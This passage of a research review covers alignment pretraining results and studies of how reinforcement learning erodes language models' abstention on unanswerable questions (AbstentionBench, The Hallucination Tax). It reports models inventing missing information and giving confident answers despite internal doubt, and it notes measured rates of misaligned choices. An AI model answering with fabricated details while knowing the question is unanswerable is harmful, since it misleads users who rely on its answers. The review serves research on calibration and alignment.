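Good examples worked even when they were added late in pretraining. In one comparison of the finished models, the rate of misaligned choices was 13.2% when the documents were spread throughout pretraining and 15.2% when they were added only in the final 1%. A developer could therefore apply the method to an existing model. The method lowered average performance on seven ability tests by two to four percentage points, compared with about one point for filtering. Tice and colleagues trained each model only once and did not try the kinds of reinforcement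 learning that leading developers now use, so it is uncertain how much of the benefit would remain in a current chatbot.

### Training that erodes abstention

Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers has made models much better at mathematics and programming, but it can also make them worse at recognizing questions that have no answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that a model should decline to answer. Some lacked essential details, some rested on a false premise, and others had no known answer. One asked how much of a medicine to give a dog, stating the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight.

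Two of the models were ordinary chatbots given extra training in step-by-step reasoning. They abstained 24% less often on average than the original chatbots, even on mathematics and science. They often invented missing information instead of pointing out that it was missing.

Kirichenko and colleagues also followed one model, Tülu 3, through its training. Fine-tuning on example answers and preference training both tended to increase abstention, except on questions that lacked essential details. The final stage, reinforcement learning with checkable answers, then reduced it. So preference training, which can harm calibration, may also improve abstention. A developer who went back to the pretrained weights to repair calibration could lose useful abstention.

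The reasoning models expressed more doubt in their written reasoning than in their final answers, and they often gave a definite answer despite that doubt. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly concludes that reasoning models register internally whether a problem can be solved but fail to abstain when it can't. The models seem to have information about when to abstain that they don't use, and an instruction listing the situations that call for abstention made them abstain more. Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that such an instruction fixes the underlying weakness.

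#### Adding problems that have no answer

Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models on about 40,000 competition problems, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer, but every problem had an answer, so that reply never earned a reward. One Qwen model declined to answer 30% of a set of unanswerable math problems before this training and only 8% afterward.

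The researchers then made 10% of the training problems unanswerable, for example by deleting a necessary number, and gave a reward of 1 for answering "I don't know" to those problems. The table compares the two kinds of training.

| Model | Unanswerable math declined, ordinary → mixed training | Unanswerable factual questions declined | Accuracy on school math |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (7B), pretrained | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% |
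| Qwen2.5 (7B), chat version | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B), chat version | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% |
| Qwen2.5-Math (1.5B), pretrained | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% |

The added problems made the three larger models decline unanswerable questions more often than they had before training weakened the habit. The Qwen chat model declined 85% of the unanswerable math problems, compared with 30% at the start. Returning to its earlier weights would have restored only the 30% rate and lost the gains in mathematics. The smallest model hardly improved with this mixture, but it declined about 90% of unanswerable questions when they made up 30% of its training problems.

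Accuracy on answerable problems usually fell by a few percentage points, and by up to 10 points on one small set of competition problems. The drop grew with the share of unanswerable problems in the training data. When half of the training problems were unanswerable, the average accuracy of the pretrained 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from about 55% to 45%.

The high refusal rates on factual questions are harder to judge. Song and colleagues take them as a sign that the models had learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge, since the training contained only mathematics. But all the answerable questions in their tests were mathematical, so a model that had learned to say "I don't know" to almost any factual question would have scored just as well. Testing the models on ordinary trivia questions would have shown whether that had happened.
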